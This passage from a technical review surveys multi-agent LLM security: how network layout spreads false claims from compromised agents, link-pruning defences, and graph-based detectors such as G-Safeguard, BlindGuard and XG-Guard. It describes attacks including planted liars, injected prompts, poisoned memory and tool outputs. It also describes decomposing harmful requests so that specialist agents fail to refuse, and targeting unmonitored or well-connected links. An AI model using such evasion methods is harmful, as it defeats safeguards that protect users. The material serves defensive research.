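
The predicted order matches the common-sense results and nearly matches the factual ones, although the calculation uses no data from the experiment. Ranking by number of links alone would put the complete graph last. Placing the attacker in the middle of the chain or at the edge of the star would probably have changed the ranking.

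This also helps explain why the chain did so badly in the tests by Huang and colleagues. In their chains, each agent did a different job, and the faulty one wrote the code that everything after it depended on. In NetSafe, every member of the chain answered the whole question, and the attacker could reach most of them only through several honest agents. The outcome also depends on how the group's final answer is chosen. NetSafe averages over the honest agents, so no single agent decides the result. If a group instead takes its answer from the last agent in a chain, an attacker who controls that agent decides the outcome, regardless of the other links.

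In NetSafe, the layout mattered mainly for plausible falsehoods, which an honest agent cannot reject on sight. When the attacker voiced crude stereotypes, honest agents rejected them almost every time in all five layouts. Dense links even helped the honest agents influence the attacker, whose own accuracy at recognizing bias rose from 4.7 to 22.8 percent in a complete graph but never exceeded 10.9 percent in a tree.

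### Corrections also need links

The mathematics results do not follow the prediction. The complete graph did best, and its honest agents' accuracy rose from 87.1 to 89.6 percent in the first few turns before declining slightly. Agents can check a mathematical argument, so an additional link may bring them more useful corrections than errors. The differences are small, however, and the complete graph lost its advantage when there were more attackers. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent with no attackers to 44 percent with five, and the chain was the most accurate layout for most of the attacker counts.

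Adding honest agents did not reliably help either. In the star network, going from seven to nine honest agents lowered accuracy on the facts from 74.9 to 71.1 percent.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured both effects of a link in the same group. They ran six GPT-3.5 agents on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and collected 500 questions that the group got right and 500 that it got wrong. On the first set they forced one agent to give a wrong answer, and on the second they gave one agent the correct answer. Then they checked whether the group's final answer flipped. For a graph $\mathcal{G}$ and question $Q$, the total effect is

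$$\mathrm{TCTE}(\mathcal{G},Q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i}}\,\mathrm{CAPE}_i(\mathcal{G},Q)$$

where $\mathrm{CAPE}_i$ is 1 if changing agent $i$'s answer flips the result and 0 if it does not, and $d_i$ is the agent's number of links.

Starting from a complete graph, the researchers removed links at random until only a chain remained. This reduced the effect of a planted error by up to 19 percent. Adding links to turn a chain into a complete graph increased the effect of a planted correct answer by 10.5 percent. The formula for these effects gives less weight to agents with many links, so the difference in how often answers flipped was probably larger. Accuracy on ordinary questions was highest with a moderate number of links.

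Shen and colleagues recommend giving accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few. Their method, EIB-Learner, estimates how errors and correct insights would spread for each question, and uses both estimates to build a graph. They also found that two learned pruning methods were no better than random graphs of moderate density at balancing the spread of errors against the spread of insights. Assigning links by accuracy is sensible for faulty agents, whose weaknesses a developer may be able to predict from their roles, but riskier against an attacker, who would gain the most by compromising an agent that has many links because it was judged accurate.

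### Harmful requests instead of wrong answers

In the studies above, a bad member misled the others about a question. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether a group of honest agents carries out a harmful request from its user. It used 100 harmful tasks for a web browser, 160 for writing code and 44 for controlling a desktop computer. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each arrangement completed. Each group had four specialists, and the star also had a coordinator.

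| Model and tasks | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, browser | 10 | 31 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, code | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o, desktop | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, browser | 9 | 37 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 70B, browser | 27 | 35 | 26 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4, browser | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, code | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, desktop | 11.4 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 6.8 |

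No layout was safest throughout. The star was the riskiest for Qwen3-VL and the mesh was the riskiest for Llama 70B, though the mesh was worse than the star by only one task in a hundred. For GPT-5.4, the layout made almost no difference on browser and code tasks. Its results on desktop tasks varied a little more, from 6.8 to 11.4 percent, but that is a difference of only two tasks.

Hagag and colleagues think refusal depends mainly on how much of the request each agent sees. In the browser star, the coordinator broke the request into single actions, such as clicking or filling in a field, and each specialist saw only its own instruction. Agents in the mesh could see the whole goal, and with GPT-4o the mesh refused 78 percent of harmful requests at the planning stage, versus 45 percent for the star. The code chain ran from design through coding and review to testing. By the time a harmful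 request reached the later agents, it looked like an ordinary specification, and the chain refused only 8 percent at the planning stage.

How work is divided among agents can affect safety more than which agents can communicate. A GPT-4o star completed 5 percent of the harmful browser tasks when one agent carried out the coordinator's plans, and 38 percent when two specialists with different tools did. The two-specialist version also did slightly better on harmless tasks than a single agent, so a developer who tested only for performance would have preferred the more dangerous design. Letting agents see more of each other's work was not a general solution, since a full shared history consistently reduced harm in only one of six combinations of layout and task.

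These results do not contradict NetSafe. Some distance from an agent making a false claim helps other agents resist it, whereas agents need to know what a harmful job is to refuse it. Hagag and colleagues did not test compromised members, but a compromised coordinator could presumably get harmful work done by splitting it up in the same way. A designer who removes links to slow misinformation should therefore make sure that agents with dangerous tools still see the original request.

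### How many links are enough

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) calculates the trade-off between giving agents enough links to catch each other's ordinary mistakes and keeping the links few enough that a false claim dies out.

For the first requirement, suppose each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its $d$ neighbors. If the answers are independent and each is right with probability $p$ above one half, more neighbors never make the vote less accurate. Let $k_\star$ be the smallest number of neighbors for which the vote is as accurate as the designer wants.

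For the second, the authors borrow from models of epidemics. An agent may not have met the claim, may have received it, may be repeating it, or may have rejected it. Let $q$ be the chance that an agent that receives the claim goes on to repeat it, and $\tau$ the average exposure that one link carries for as long as the sender repeats it. The early growth of the claim then depends on

$$R_{\text{err}} = q\,\tau\,\rho(A)$$

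where $\rho(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. If every agent has $k$ neighbors, $\rho(A)$ is simply $k$. The claim tends to die out when $R_{\text{err}}$ is below one and to spread when it is above one. In any graph where all agents have at least $k_\star$ neighbors, $\rho(A)$ is at least $k_\star$, so a regular graph, in which all agents have the same number of neighbors, satisfies both requirements only if

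$$k_\star \le k < \frac{1}{q\tau}$$

In the paper's example, 32 agents are each right 65 percent of the time, and reaching the target of 90 percent takes 16 neighbors per agent. With $\tau = 0.12$ and $q = 1/3$, the claim dies out below 25 neighbors, so any regular graph with 16 to 24 neighbors per agent meets both requirements. If agents are twice as gullible, the upper limit falls to 12.5 and no graph meets both, so the designer would have to make agents check claims more carefully.

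The upper limit assumes that each extra link adds the same amount of exposure. If a sender instead divides a fixed total influence $b$ among its recipients, $R_{\text{err}}$ equals $qb$ however many links there are. Real agents may fall somewhere in between. A message is no less persuasive when an agent sends it to ten readers, but a reader who receives ten messages may give each less weight, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The lower limit is probably too optimistic, because agents that run on the same model often make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent.

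Niu and colleagues also planted false claims among six grok-4.3 agents. On average, 0.67 immediate neighbors accepted the claim in a cycle, 1.33 when each agent had four neighbors, and 1.67 in a complete graph. The share of exposed neighbors that accepted it was one third in all three networks. But the agents were given numbers for how reliable their own source and the incoming report were. In all 420 decisions, they followed the more reliable one, or answered that they were unsure when the numbers were equal. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents, but it is little evidence of how gullible agents are without such numbers.

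### Searching for a resilient graph

A designer can also let a program choose the layout. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, look for graphs that withstand random failures, where each agent in each round has a probability $p$ of giving a random answer. If $F(p)$ is the group's accuracy at that error rate, they define its resilience as

$$R(\mathcal{G})=\frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp$$

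so a group that loses no accuracy as failures increase scores 1. Measuring this can take hours for a single graph. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network on 7,936 examples to predict whether a group with a given graph would answer a given question correctly, which it did with 86 percent accuracy. They then used its predictions as the reward for training a language model to write out graphs within a limit on agents and links. In a second stage, another model rewrites each agent's instructions, using cases where its neighbors had corrected it and cases where they had misled it.

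ResMAS had higher resilience than four other methods in all 27 combinations of task, group size and number of links. Its advantage was clearest in some of the smaller groups. On difficult mathematics problems with ten agents and ten links, it scored 0.813 and the next best method scored 0.785. With twenty agents and sixty links, the scores were 0.853 and 0.846. Removing either stage of ResMAS lowered resilience. Because the measure divides by accuracy without failures, an inaccurate group can still score well. One example that the researchers gave their graph-writing model had an accuracy of 0.406 and a resilience of 0.812.

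In these tests, resilience generally rose with the number of links, contrary to the advice in NetSafe. This makes sense for random failures, because an agent that fails in one round will probably recover in the next and random wrong answers rarely agree, so additional neighbors mostly supply good information. But Zhou and colleagues did not test their graphs against an attacker, who can choose the best-placed agent to compromise and repeat the same falsehood every round.

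The graph they show in detail might still hold up reasonably well because it is regular, meaning that every agent has the same number of links, so there is no hub to capture. Niu and colleagues also arrive at regular graphs, but for a different reason, which is that these spread errors least among the graphs that meet their reliability target. Neither result guarantees a correct answer when some members are hostile. Such a guarantee needs both a suitable graph, such as the r-robust graphs of control theory, and a rule for which messages each agent should ignore.

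## Removing links that the task does not need

A designer who doesn't know which layout is best can start with a densely connected group, give it some practice tasks and remove the links that don't help it solve them. Researchers developed this kind of pruning mainly to reduce the cost of the messages agents read, but several also present it as a defense. A compromised agent presumably contributes little to correct answers, so its links should be among the first removed, without anyone having to identify it as malicious. The evidence that pruning works as a defense is weaker than it appears from the published scores.

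### How AgentPrune chooses what to cut

The approach began with AgentPrune, which Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cut the Crap*. They found that randomly removing 10 to 30 percent of the links between four GPT-3.5 agents improved the group's performance on MMLU by up to 2.83 percent. They call links redundant if the group does at least as well without them.

AgentPrune uses separate adjacency matrices for links within a round and links between rounds. Within a round, the agents speak in order, and a link carries one agent's message to an agent that speaks later. Between rounds, a link carries an agent's last message into the next round. AgentPrune adds a mask to each matrix, with one adjustable number per link. The higher the number, the more likely the link is to be included when the program draws a graph at random.

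To train the masks $S$, the program draws $M$ graphs, lets the agents work on each one and scores the results. Let $\phi(G_k)$ be the score of graph $G_k$, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p_S(G_k)$ be the product of the mask values of the links in that graph. The program then adjusts the masks by a policy gradient, a standard technique from reinforcement learning:

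$$\nabla_S\,\mathbb{E}[\phi] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\phi(G_k)\,\nabla_S \log p_S(G_k)$$

Suppose two links both have the value 0.5, and each appears in six of ten graphs. Five of the first link's graphs gave the right answer, but only two of the second's did. The gradient is 5/(10 × 0.5) = 1 for the first link and 0.4 for the second, so the first link's value increases more. The calculation uses only the final scores, not information about who wrote what.

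A second term in the objective penalizes the rank of each mask, which is roughly the number of different patterns in who listens to whom. Since rank is hard to minimize directly, AgentPrune minimizes the sum of the mask's singular values instead. Zhang and colleagues call this a sparsity term and expect it to filter out noisy and malicious messages, citing earlier work in which low-rank graphs withstood attacks better. But a low-rank mask can still have many links, since a matrix filled with ones has rank one. AgentPrune guarantees a sparser graph with a final cut, which deletes a fixed percentage of the links, those with the lowest mask values. It uses the remaining graph from then on. For sets of short questions, it trains on only the first five or ten questions.

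On MMLU, AgentPrune did slightly better than GPTSwarm, another method that learns its links, and cost $5.60 instead of about $44.

### Tests with a planted liar

To test attacks, Zhang and colleagues picked one agent at random and either told it to lie and mislead the others or replaced its model with a program that returned random text. In a group where every agent was linked to every other, one lying agent lowered accuracy on MMLU from 83.1 to 78.4 percent. When the group used AgentPrune, its accuracy was 84.7 percent without the lying agent and 83.9 percent with it. AgentPrune also raised the scores of two other attacked systems, AutoGen and DyLAN, by up to 6.3 percent, but made little difference to GPTSwarm.

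The researchers do not say whether the liar in these attacks was already lying while the masks were being trained. If it was, graphs in which other agents received its messages would have produced more wrong answers, and its links would have ended up with lower mask values than others. If it began lying only after the cut, pruning helped only to the extent that the agent happened to have few links left. It is also unclear how much the rank term contributed. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, they reported accuracy only without an attacker, and that changed by little more than one percentage point at most.

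### What later methods change

AgentPrune removes the same links in every round and does not remove agents. *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each round its own graph and prunes in two passes. The first pass trains the links within rounds and drops the agents with the smallest total link weight from each round, so an agent may speak in the first round and be absent from the second. The second pass trains the remaining links from scratch and removes the weakest.

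With Llama 3 8B, AgentDropout averaged 68.7 percent on six tests, compared with 66.5 for AgentPrune and 65.7 for the unpruned group. Replacing the first pass with a random choice of agents lowered the average to 66.7, and using random links in the second pass lowered it to 66.1. So practice tasks seem useful for identifying which agents and links matter for ordinary work. The paper's test of "structure robustness" uses different starting layouts but includes no adversary.

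A single graph for all questions may also suit some of them badly. In one of AgentPrune's graphs for MMLU, which covers many subjects, the psychologist agent lost all its outgoing links. Removing those links could be sensible on average but harmful on a question about psychology. *G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) instead generates a graph for each question. A neural network takes the question and a description of each agent's model, role and tools, and outputs a probability for each possible link. Extra terms in the training objective keep the graph sparse and close to a simple starting graph, here a chain. The network learns by policy gradient from 40 or 80 questions. For the task of writing a function that measures the length of a string, it kept only two of five agents, an algorithm designer and a programmer.

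An attack on the instructions of one of the five agents lowered G-Designer's accuracy from 84.5 to 84.2 percent on MMLU and from 95.0 to 92.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Unlike the AgentPrune study, this one tested the sparsity term under attack. Without the term, the losses grew from 0.3 to 0.9 points on MMLU and from 2.5 to 3.7 on GSM8K, so the term appears to help a little. But one variant of G-Designer gained 0.7 points on MMLU when attacked, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise.

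Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSieve*, prune gradually while the group works. At first, a link's score depends on how well the two agents' roles fit together, which the program estimates from the similarity of their descriptions and from another language model's rating. Experience then takes over. The score of link $e$ after $t$ of $T$ steps is

$$E_e(t)=\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\alpha_0\,C_e+\Big[\beta_0+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_0)\frac{t}{T}\Big]H_e(t)$$

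where $C_e$ is the role-fit score, $H_e(t)$ is the link's share of all the credit for correct answers so far, and $\alpha_0$, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_{\max}$ set the weights. The program groups agents that work well together and first cuts weak links between groups, so that it does not isolate useful agents by accident.

With a malicious agent in the group, SafeSieve lost an average of 1.23 percentage points on three tests, AgentDropout lost 2.21 and AgentPrune lost 4.59. In a second comparison, which the paper describes as injecting low-quality agents, SafeSieve lost 2.89 points on MMLU and AgentPrune lost 7.32. SafeSieve lost less than AgentPrune in both comparisons, but the size of the losses varies between experiments. AgentPrune lost only 0.8 points on MMLU in its own paper and 4.99 in the first comparison, which used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.

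SafeSieve also relies partly on judging which agents look suspicious. According to Zhang and colleagues, the rating model gave malicious agents initial weights of 0.1 to 0.3 and normal agents 0.7 to 0.9, and the program typically identified the malicious ones within 30 batches of tasks. A compromised agent with an ordinary role description would presumably start with an ordinary weight and could do harm until its record exposed it.

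### Whether the useless links are the dangerous ones

Pruning for security should remove the links over which a false message would do a lot of damage, even though pruning for efficiency removes only those that contribute little to the task. The most direct evidence suggests that the dangerous links are usually useful ones.

It comes from a method that ranks links instead of removing them. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, wanted to help operators who can afford to monitor only some of a group's links. MESA averages eight rankings of each link $e$:

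$$\mathrm{MESA}(e)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{f=1}^{8}\tilde r_f(e)$$

where $\tilde r_f(e)$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when measure $f$ indicates more risk. Six measures come from the graph. A link counts as riskier if many shortest paths use it or if messages have no short way around it, and as less risky if the agents at its ends have many other links, because they can then compare sources. The other two come from practice tasks. One is how much accuracy the group loses without the link, and the other is how much it loses when filler text replaces the link's messages.

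These last two measure a link's usefulness, which pruning is meant to preserve, but MESA uses them as signs of danger. To test the ranking, Li and colleagues put plausible false information on one link at a time and counted how often a correct result became wrong. In their main scenario, five agents with different information handled customers' requests for refunds, exchanges and repairs. Compared with the graph measures alone, adding the first usefulness measure raised the share of successful attacks that started on the top-ranked fifth of links by 14.3 percentage points, and adding the second raised it by 19.4.

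It makes sense that useful links are often dangerous when each agent holds facts that the others lack. The supervisor has to rely on the database agent's report, so the link between them is both necessary and dangerous. But usefulness and danger do not match exactly. The top fifth of links in MESA's full ranking accounted for 42.9 percent of successful attacks, so more than half started on lower-ranked links. Cutting useless links can therefore remove some danger, but it tends to leave the most dangerous links in place.

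Removing links may even make the remaining ones more dangerous, because there are fewer alternatives to them. In the customer-service scenario, a false message on one link succeeded about 35 percent of the time in a chain and 10 percent in a complete graph. These figures probably make the complete graph look safer than it is, because the main experiment corrupted only one link, while a compromised agent could send the same falsehood on all its outgoing links at once.

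When a group needs a link, it can check the link's messages instead of removing it. Li and colleagues placed a detector on selected links to test whether each message agreed with the receiver's other evidence. The detector prevented 32.2 percent of attacks when placed on the fifth of links that MESA ranked highest, 14.0 percent on randomly chosen links, and 34.0 percent on all links. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was 93.3 percent with MESA's choice and 90.9 percent with every link monitored, because the detector also blocks some honest messages. The ranking is much less useful against an attacker who knows which links are protected, though varying the choice from run to run helped somewhat. MESA also helps less in debates, where all agents see the whole question and can often correct a false message themselves.

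### The same cut can stop a lie or a correction

Suppose four agents speak in order. A researcher looks up a figure, a checker compares it with the source, an analyst interprets it and a writer gives the final answer. Each agent reads the messages of every agent before it, which makes six links. If the researcher and the checker disagree, the analyst follows the checker. The writer uses the figure that appears in most messages.

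In the practice tasks, the researcher is always right and the checker agrees, so the checker's links to the analyst and the writer never change the answer. A program that prunes for efficiency therefore removes them. Suppose the correct figure in a later task is 40.

| Later task | Researcher's figure | Checker's figure | Answer with six links | Answer with four links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checker is compromised | 40 | 50 | 50 (wrong) | 40 (right) |
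| The researcher makes a mistake | 50 | 40 | 40 (right) | 50 (wrong) |

In the first row, removing the links stops the checker's false claim from persuading the analyst, after which the two would have outvoted the researcher two to one. In the second row, it removes the only correction to the researcher's error. The final answer is always the checker's figure with six links and the researcher's with four, so pruning helps overall only if the checker is compromised more often than the researcher is wrong.

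Practice tasks give a poor estimate of the second rate and, if the checker behaves well, no information about the first. A researcher that errs in one task out of fifty has an 82 percent chance of making no mistakes in ten practice tasks, the most that AgentPrune uses for short questions. With 40 tasks, as in AgentDropout, the chance is still 45 percent. If the researcher makes no mistakes during practice, the checker would look unnecessary.

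Removing a few links from a dense group may also do little to stop a false claim. In the 12 tasks that Niu and colleagues followed to the end in their six-agent experiment, a third of the other agents eventually accepted the claim whether the group had 15 links or 12. The share fell to a fifth only when six links were left. AgentDropout's second pass removes 10 to 20 percent of links, which is no more than the 20 percent cut from 15 links to 12 that made no difference here.

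### Agents that turn later and agents that disagree

An agent may behave well during training and be compromised afterwards. AgentPrune and AgentDropout do not change their graphs after training, so such an agent keeps its links. In AgentPrune's graph for MMLU, the knowledge expert agent had many outgoing links, which would make it a good target. The attack tests chose the adversary at random, so they measure average damage, not the damage when an attacker picks the most influential agent.

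G-Designer generates a new graph for every question, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its robustness to an ability to detect malicious inputs during training. But its description of each agent covers the agent's model, role and tools, not its memory. False records in an agent's memory would not change that description, so G-Designer would have no basis for cutting the agent off.

SafeSieve learns slowly from new results because it counts all past successes equally. Suppose four links have each earned credit for 100 correct answers, so each has a 25 percent share. One of the senders is then compromised, and its link earns nothing over the next 20 correct answers while the other three earn credit for all of them. The compromised sender's link still has 100 of the 460 credits, or about 22 percent. SafeSieve also stops pruning once it has removed a set proportion of links, so it cannot cut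 off an agent that is compromised after that. It is hard to judge from existing tests how much this matters in practice, since Yang and colleagues find that many of them fix the attacker's position and powers for the whole run.

Pruning can also remove the links of honest dissenters. SafeSieve credits a link only if it contributed to a correct answer, so an agent that is right but fails to persuade a mistaken group gets no credit. An agent that repeats the majority's view may share the credit whenever the majority is right. The dissenter's link can therefore end up with a low score, and SafeSieve does not restore links it has cut. AgentPrune's training has a similar bias, although a dissenter that changes the outcome during training can get a high value for its links.

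A designer could make the practice tasks more informative by telling an agent to lie in some of them and giving only one agent the right answer in others. Shen and colleagues planted wrong and right answers in this way to measure how a layout spreads each. The same tests could show whether a link that looks useless in ordinary work is the one that carries a correction.

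## Finding compromised agents from the graph of their messages

Pruning removes links between agents before a run, so it does little about an agent that turns hostile later. Other defenses examine messages during the run, estimate how likely each agent is to be compromised, and isolate the most suspicious ones. G-Safeguard introduced this approach for language-model agents. Later systems were designed to work without examples of attacks, explain why an agent was flagged, or use the conversation history. These defenses usually find most of the attackers in published tests, but they don't check whether an agent's claims are true, which matters when an honest agent disagrees with the rest.

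### How G-Safeguard scores an agent

At the end of each round, G-Safeguard uses a small language model, SentenceBERT, to convert the agents' messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Each agent gets an embedding $h_i^{(0)}$ of what it has written so far. Each link gets an embedding $e_{ij}$ that combines all the messages agent $j$ has sent to agent $i$.

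A graph neural network then processes these lists. This is a program that repeatedly updates each node's numbers by mixing them with its neighbors' numbers, using weights learned from examples. One update, called a layer, is

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{COMB}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGR}\big\{\psi(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ij}) : A_{ij}=1\big\}\Big)$$

Here $\psi$ combines a sender's numbers with those of its link, AGGR pools the results from all the agents that $i$ receives messages from, and COMB merges the pool with $i$'s own numbers. After one layer, an agent's numbers reflect its own text and its neighbors' texts, and after two layers they also reflect the messages its neighbors received. In principle, the network can therefore learn to treat an answer as ordinary when all of an agent's sources gave the same answer, and as suspicious when they all disagreed with it.

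After the last layer $L$, a learned function $f$ turns each agent's list into a single number, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_i = \sigma\big(f(h_i^{(L)})\big)$$

The result is the estimated probability that agent $i$ is an attacker. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of high-risk agents. Wang and colleagues mention that a developer could instead filter these agents' messages or warn the user.

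The training is supervised, which means that the examples must come with labels for the attackers. If $y_i$ is 1 for an attacker and 0 for an honest agent, each agent adds a penalty of

$$-\big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

An attacker whose estimated probability of being an attacker is 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.11, and one whose estimated probability is 0.1 incurs a penalty of 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to make the average penalty small.

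### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents. They generated random graphs containing 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the possible links, combined them with quiz questions and sampled 800 of the combinations. The data included the prompt and memory attacks described earlier, as well as tool attacks. The researchers took the tool attacks from InjecAgent, a collection of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, and chose cases that had failed against GPT-4o-mini.

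They then tested G-Safeguard on five models in chains, trees, stars and random graphs. The table gives the results for chains of GPT-4o-mini agents. The attack success rate (ASR) here is calculated over individual agents and includes their ordinary mistakes.

| Attack | At the start | After three rounds, undefended | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected prompts, CommonsenseQA | 29.06 | 45.93 | 27.50 |
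| Injected prompts, MMLU | 19.59 | 34.46 | 21.96 |
| Injected prompts, GSM8K | 11.25 | 15.24 | 9.58 |
| Tools | 3.07 | 36.54 | 2.96 |
| Memory | 8.78 | 18.13 | 9.95 |

The defended runs on CommonsenseQA began at 26.88 percent, so G-Safeguard kept the false answers from spreading but did not correct the initial ones. It made less difference on GSM8K, where the attackers persuaded few agents even without a defense.

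Over all 20 combinations of model and layout, G-Safeguard lowered the ASR after three rounds by an average of 21.38 percentage points for injected prompts on CommonsenseQA and 22.01 on MMLU. The reported average drops are 12.67 points for tool attacks and 16.27 for memory attacks. The memory average seems to include a misprint, because the paper lists the drop from 18.13 to 9.95 in the table above as 33.58 points, which is the drop for tool attacks. With the correct value of 8.18, the memory average is about 15 points.

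The average for tool attacks hides large differences between models. G-Safeguard lowered the ASR by 34 points for GPT-4o-mini, whose conversations it had trained on, but raised it by almost 7 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with increases in all four layouts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the detector generalizes across models, which is true of the quizzes and memory attacks but not of tool attacks.

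Wang and colleagues trained the detector on groups of eight agents, and it also worked without retraining on groups of 20 to 80. For groups of 65 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11.54 percent with the defense and 50.77 percent without it. A graph neural network can run on groups of different sizes because it applies the same update to every node.

### Training without examples of attacks

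Labels are a serious limitation, since a defender may have no recordings of the next attack. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train a detector only on conversations among honest agents. This is called unsupervised detection, although the training creates its own artificial attackers. It picks some honest agents and disturbs their embeddings $x_i$ by

$$\tilde x_i = x_i + \alpha\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,\frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert \epsilon_i\rVert}$$

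where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the value in the experiments, an embedding moves by 80 percent of its own length in a random direction. An appendix describes this noise as sensitive to meaning, but the formula makes every direction equally likely.

BlindGuard describes each agent by its own embedding, a weighted sum of its neighbors' embeddings, and the average for the whole group. A small neural network compresses the three into a new list $z_i$. Training pulls the lists of honest agents together and pushes those of the disturbed agents away. In use, the anomaly score is simply how little an agent resembles the group:

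$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. The calculation is cheap. Three rounds of conversation took 0.56 minutes with BlindGuard and 0.53 without it.

In the main tests, every group contained exactly three attackers, and Miao and colleagues had each detector flag three agents. They report accuracy as the AUC, which normally measures how often a detector ranks an attacker above an honest agent, so guessing scores 50 percent. The printed values fit a simpler calculation that uses only the three flags, for groups of eight. If they were calculated this way, a detector that finds a share $r$ of the attackers has an AUC of $0.2 + 0.8r$.

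BlindGuard's AUC averaged 79 percent over 24 combinations of attack and layout, compared with 99 percent for G-Safeguard. These averages imply that BlindGuard found about 74 percent of the attackers and G-Safeguard 98 percent. Both methods always flagged three agents, so each time BlindGuard missed an attacker, it cut an honest agent's links instead. This happened about 0.8 times per run.

The loss in protection was smaller than one would expect from these figures. For prompt injection attacks on CommonsenseQA with the agents connected in a chain, the attack success rate after three rounds was 42.33 percent without a defense, 23.67 percent with BlindGuard and 19.33 percent with G-Safeguard.

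Labels help a detector a great deal against known attacks but much less against new ones, where BlindGuard, which does without labels, has the advantage. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on injected prompts and tested it on memory attacks. Its AUC was 60 to 64 percent, depending on the layout, compared with 73 to 79 percent for BlindGuard. In a chain, the attack success rate was 19 percent with G-Safeguard and 9 percent with BlindGuard.

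A defender would not normally know how many attackers there are. Miao and colleagues also tried flagging every agent that scored above a fixed threshold. In most cases this worked about as well as flagging three agents, but for memory attacks in a star network, the attack success rate was 15.67 percent with the threshold, 9.33 percent when three agents were flagged, and 27.00 percent without a defense.

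### Which links BlindGuard removes

Miao and colleagues describe their isolation step as "bidirectional edge pruning", meaning that a flagged agent can neither send nor receive messages. The printed formula does something else. It keeps the links

$$\mathcal{E}^{+} = \{\, e_{ij} \in \mathcal{E} : v_i \notin \mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{atk}} \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is the set of flagged agents. The condition tests only the first agent of each link. Cutting both directions would also require $v_j \notin \mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{atk}}$.

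In the update rule that follows the formula, $e_{ij}$ carries agent $i$'s message to agent $j$. Read this way, the formula removes the messages flagged agents send and keeps those they receive, as G-Safeguard does. The pseudocode in the appendix does the same. But an earlier definition in the same paper uses $e_{ij}$ for the link over which agent $i$ reads agent $j$. Under that definition, the formula would block only the attacker's incoming messages, which would not protect the other agents. A developer who implements the method should therefore follow the pseudocode.

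Removing only outgoing links is enough to stop the spread, and it may be better when the detector is wrong, because an honest agent that still receives messages can keep improving its answer. An infected agent may also recover. However, the pseudocode forms the final answer from all the agents' responses, for instance by majority vote, so isolated attackers would still vote. Three attackers cannot outvote five honest agents that agree, but they could decide the result if two of the five made an ordinary mistake.

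### Looking at single words

An embedding of a whole message may obscure a short malicious passage in an otherwise normal reply. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds embeddings of single tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its detector, XG-Guard, also needs no labelled attacks. At both the sentence and token levels, XG-Guard runs a graph neural network and averages the agents' embeddings into a "theme" for the conversation. An agent's sentence score is its distance from the sentence theme, and its token score is the average distance of its tokens from the token theme.

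XG-Guard puts both scores on a common scale, written $\hat s$, and combines them as

$$s = \hat s^{\,\mathrm{sent}} + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat s^{\,\mathrm{sent}}, \hat s^{\,\mathrm{tok}}\big)\,\hat s^{\,\mathrm{tok}}$$

The covariance is positive if the sentence and token scores tend to rank agents alike and negative if they tend to rank them in opposite orders. When it is negative, the formula reverses the token scores. This helps when a few striking words pull the token theme toward the attacker and make honest agents look unusual. For tool attacks in a tree, a plain average of the two scores gave an AUC of 48 percent, sentence scores alone gave 91 percent, and the covariance formula gave almost 100 percent. With this formula, token scores cannot correct a sentence ranking that is itself reversed.

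Pan and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same attacks. The table shows their results averaged over 24 combinations of attack and layout with GPT-4o-mini agents. The share of attackers found is again based on the assumption that the AUC comes from the three flags.

| Detector | Labelled attacks needed | AUC | Attackers found | ASR after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 30.2 |
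| BlindGuard | No | 78.2 | 73 | 16.5 |
| XG-Guard | No | 95.5 | 94 | 11.1 |
| G-Safeguard | Yes | 98.6 | 98 | 10.3 |

XG-Guard thus closes most of the gap to supervised detection. For injected prompts on CommonsenseQA, its AUC was 87.11 percent in chains and 89.78 percent in trees, although Pan and colleagues write that it exceeded 90 percent in every setting.

XG-Guard can also color each token by its contribution to the score. In the printed examples it highlights phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details", which would help a person decide whether an alarm is justified. It sometimes highlights punctuation, because a comma's embedding includes some of the meaning of the surrounding words. The colors mark unusual wording, so a reader still has to judge whether the statement is false.

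### Using the history of the conversation

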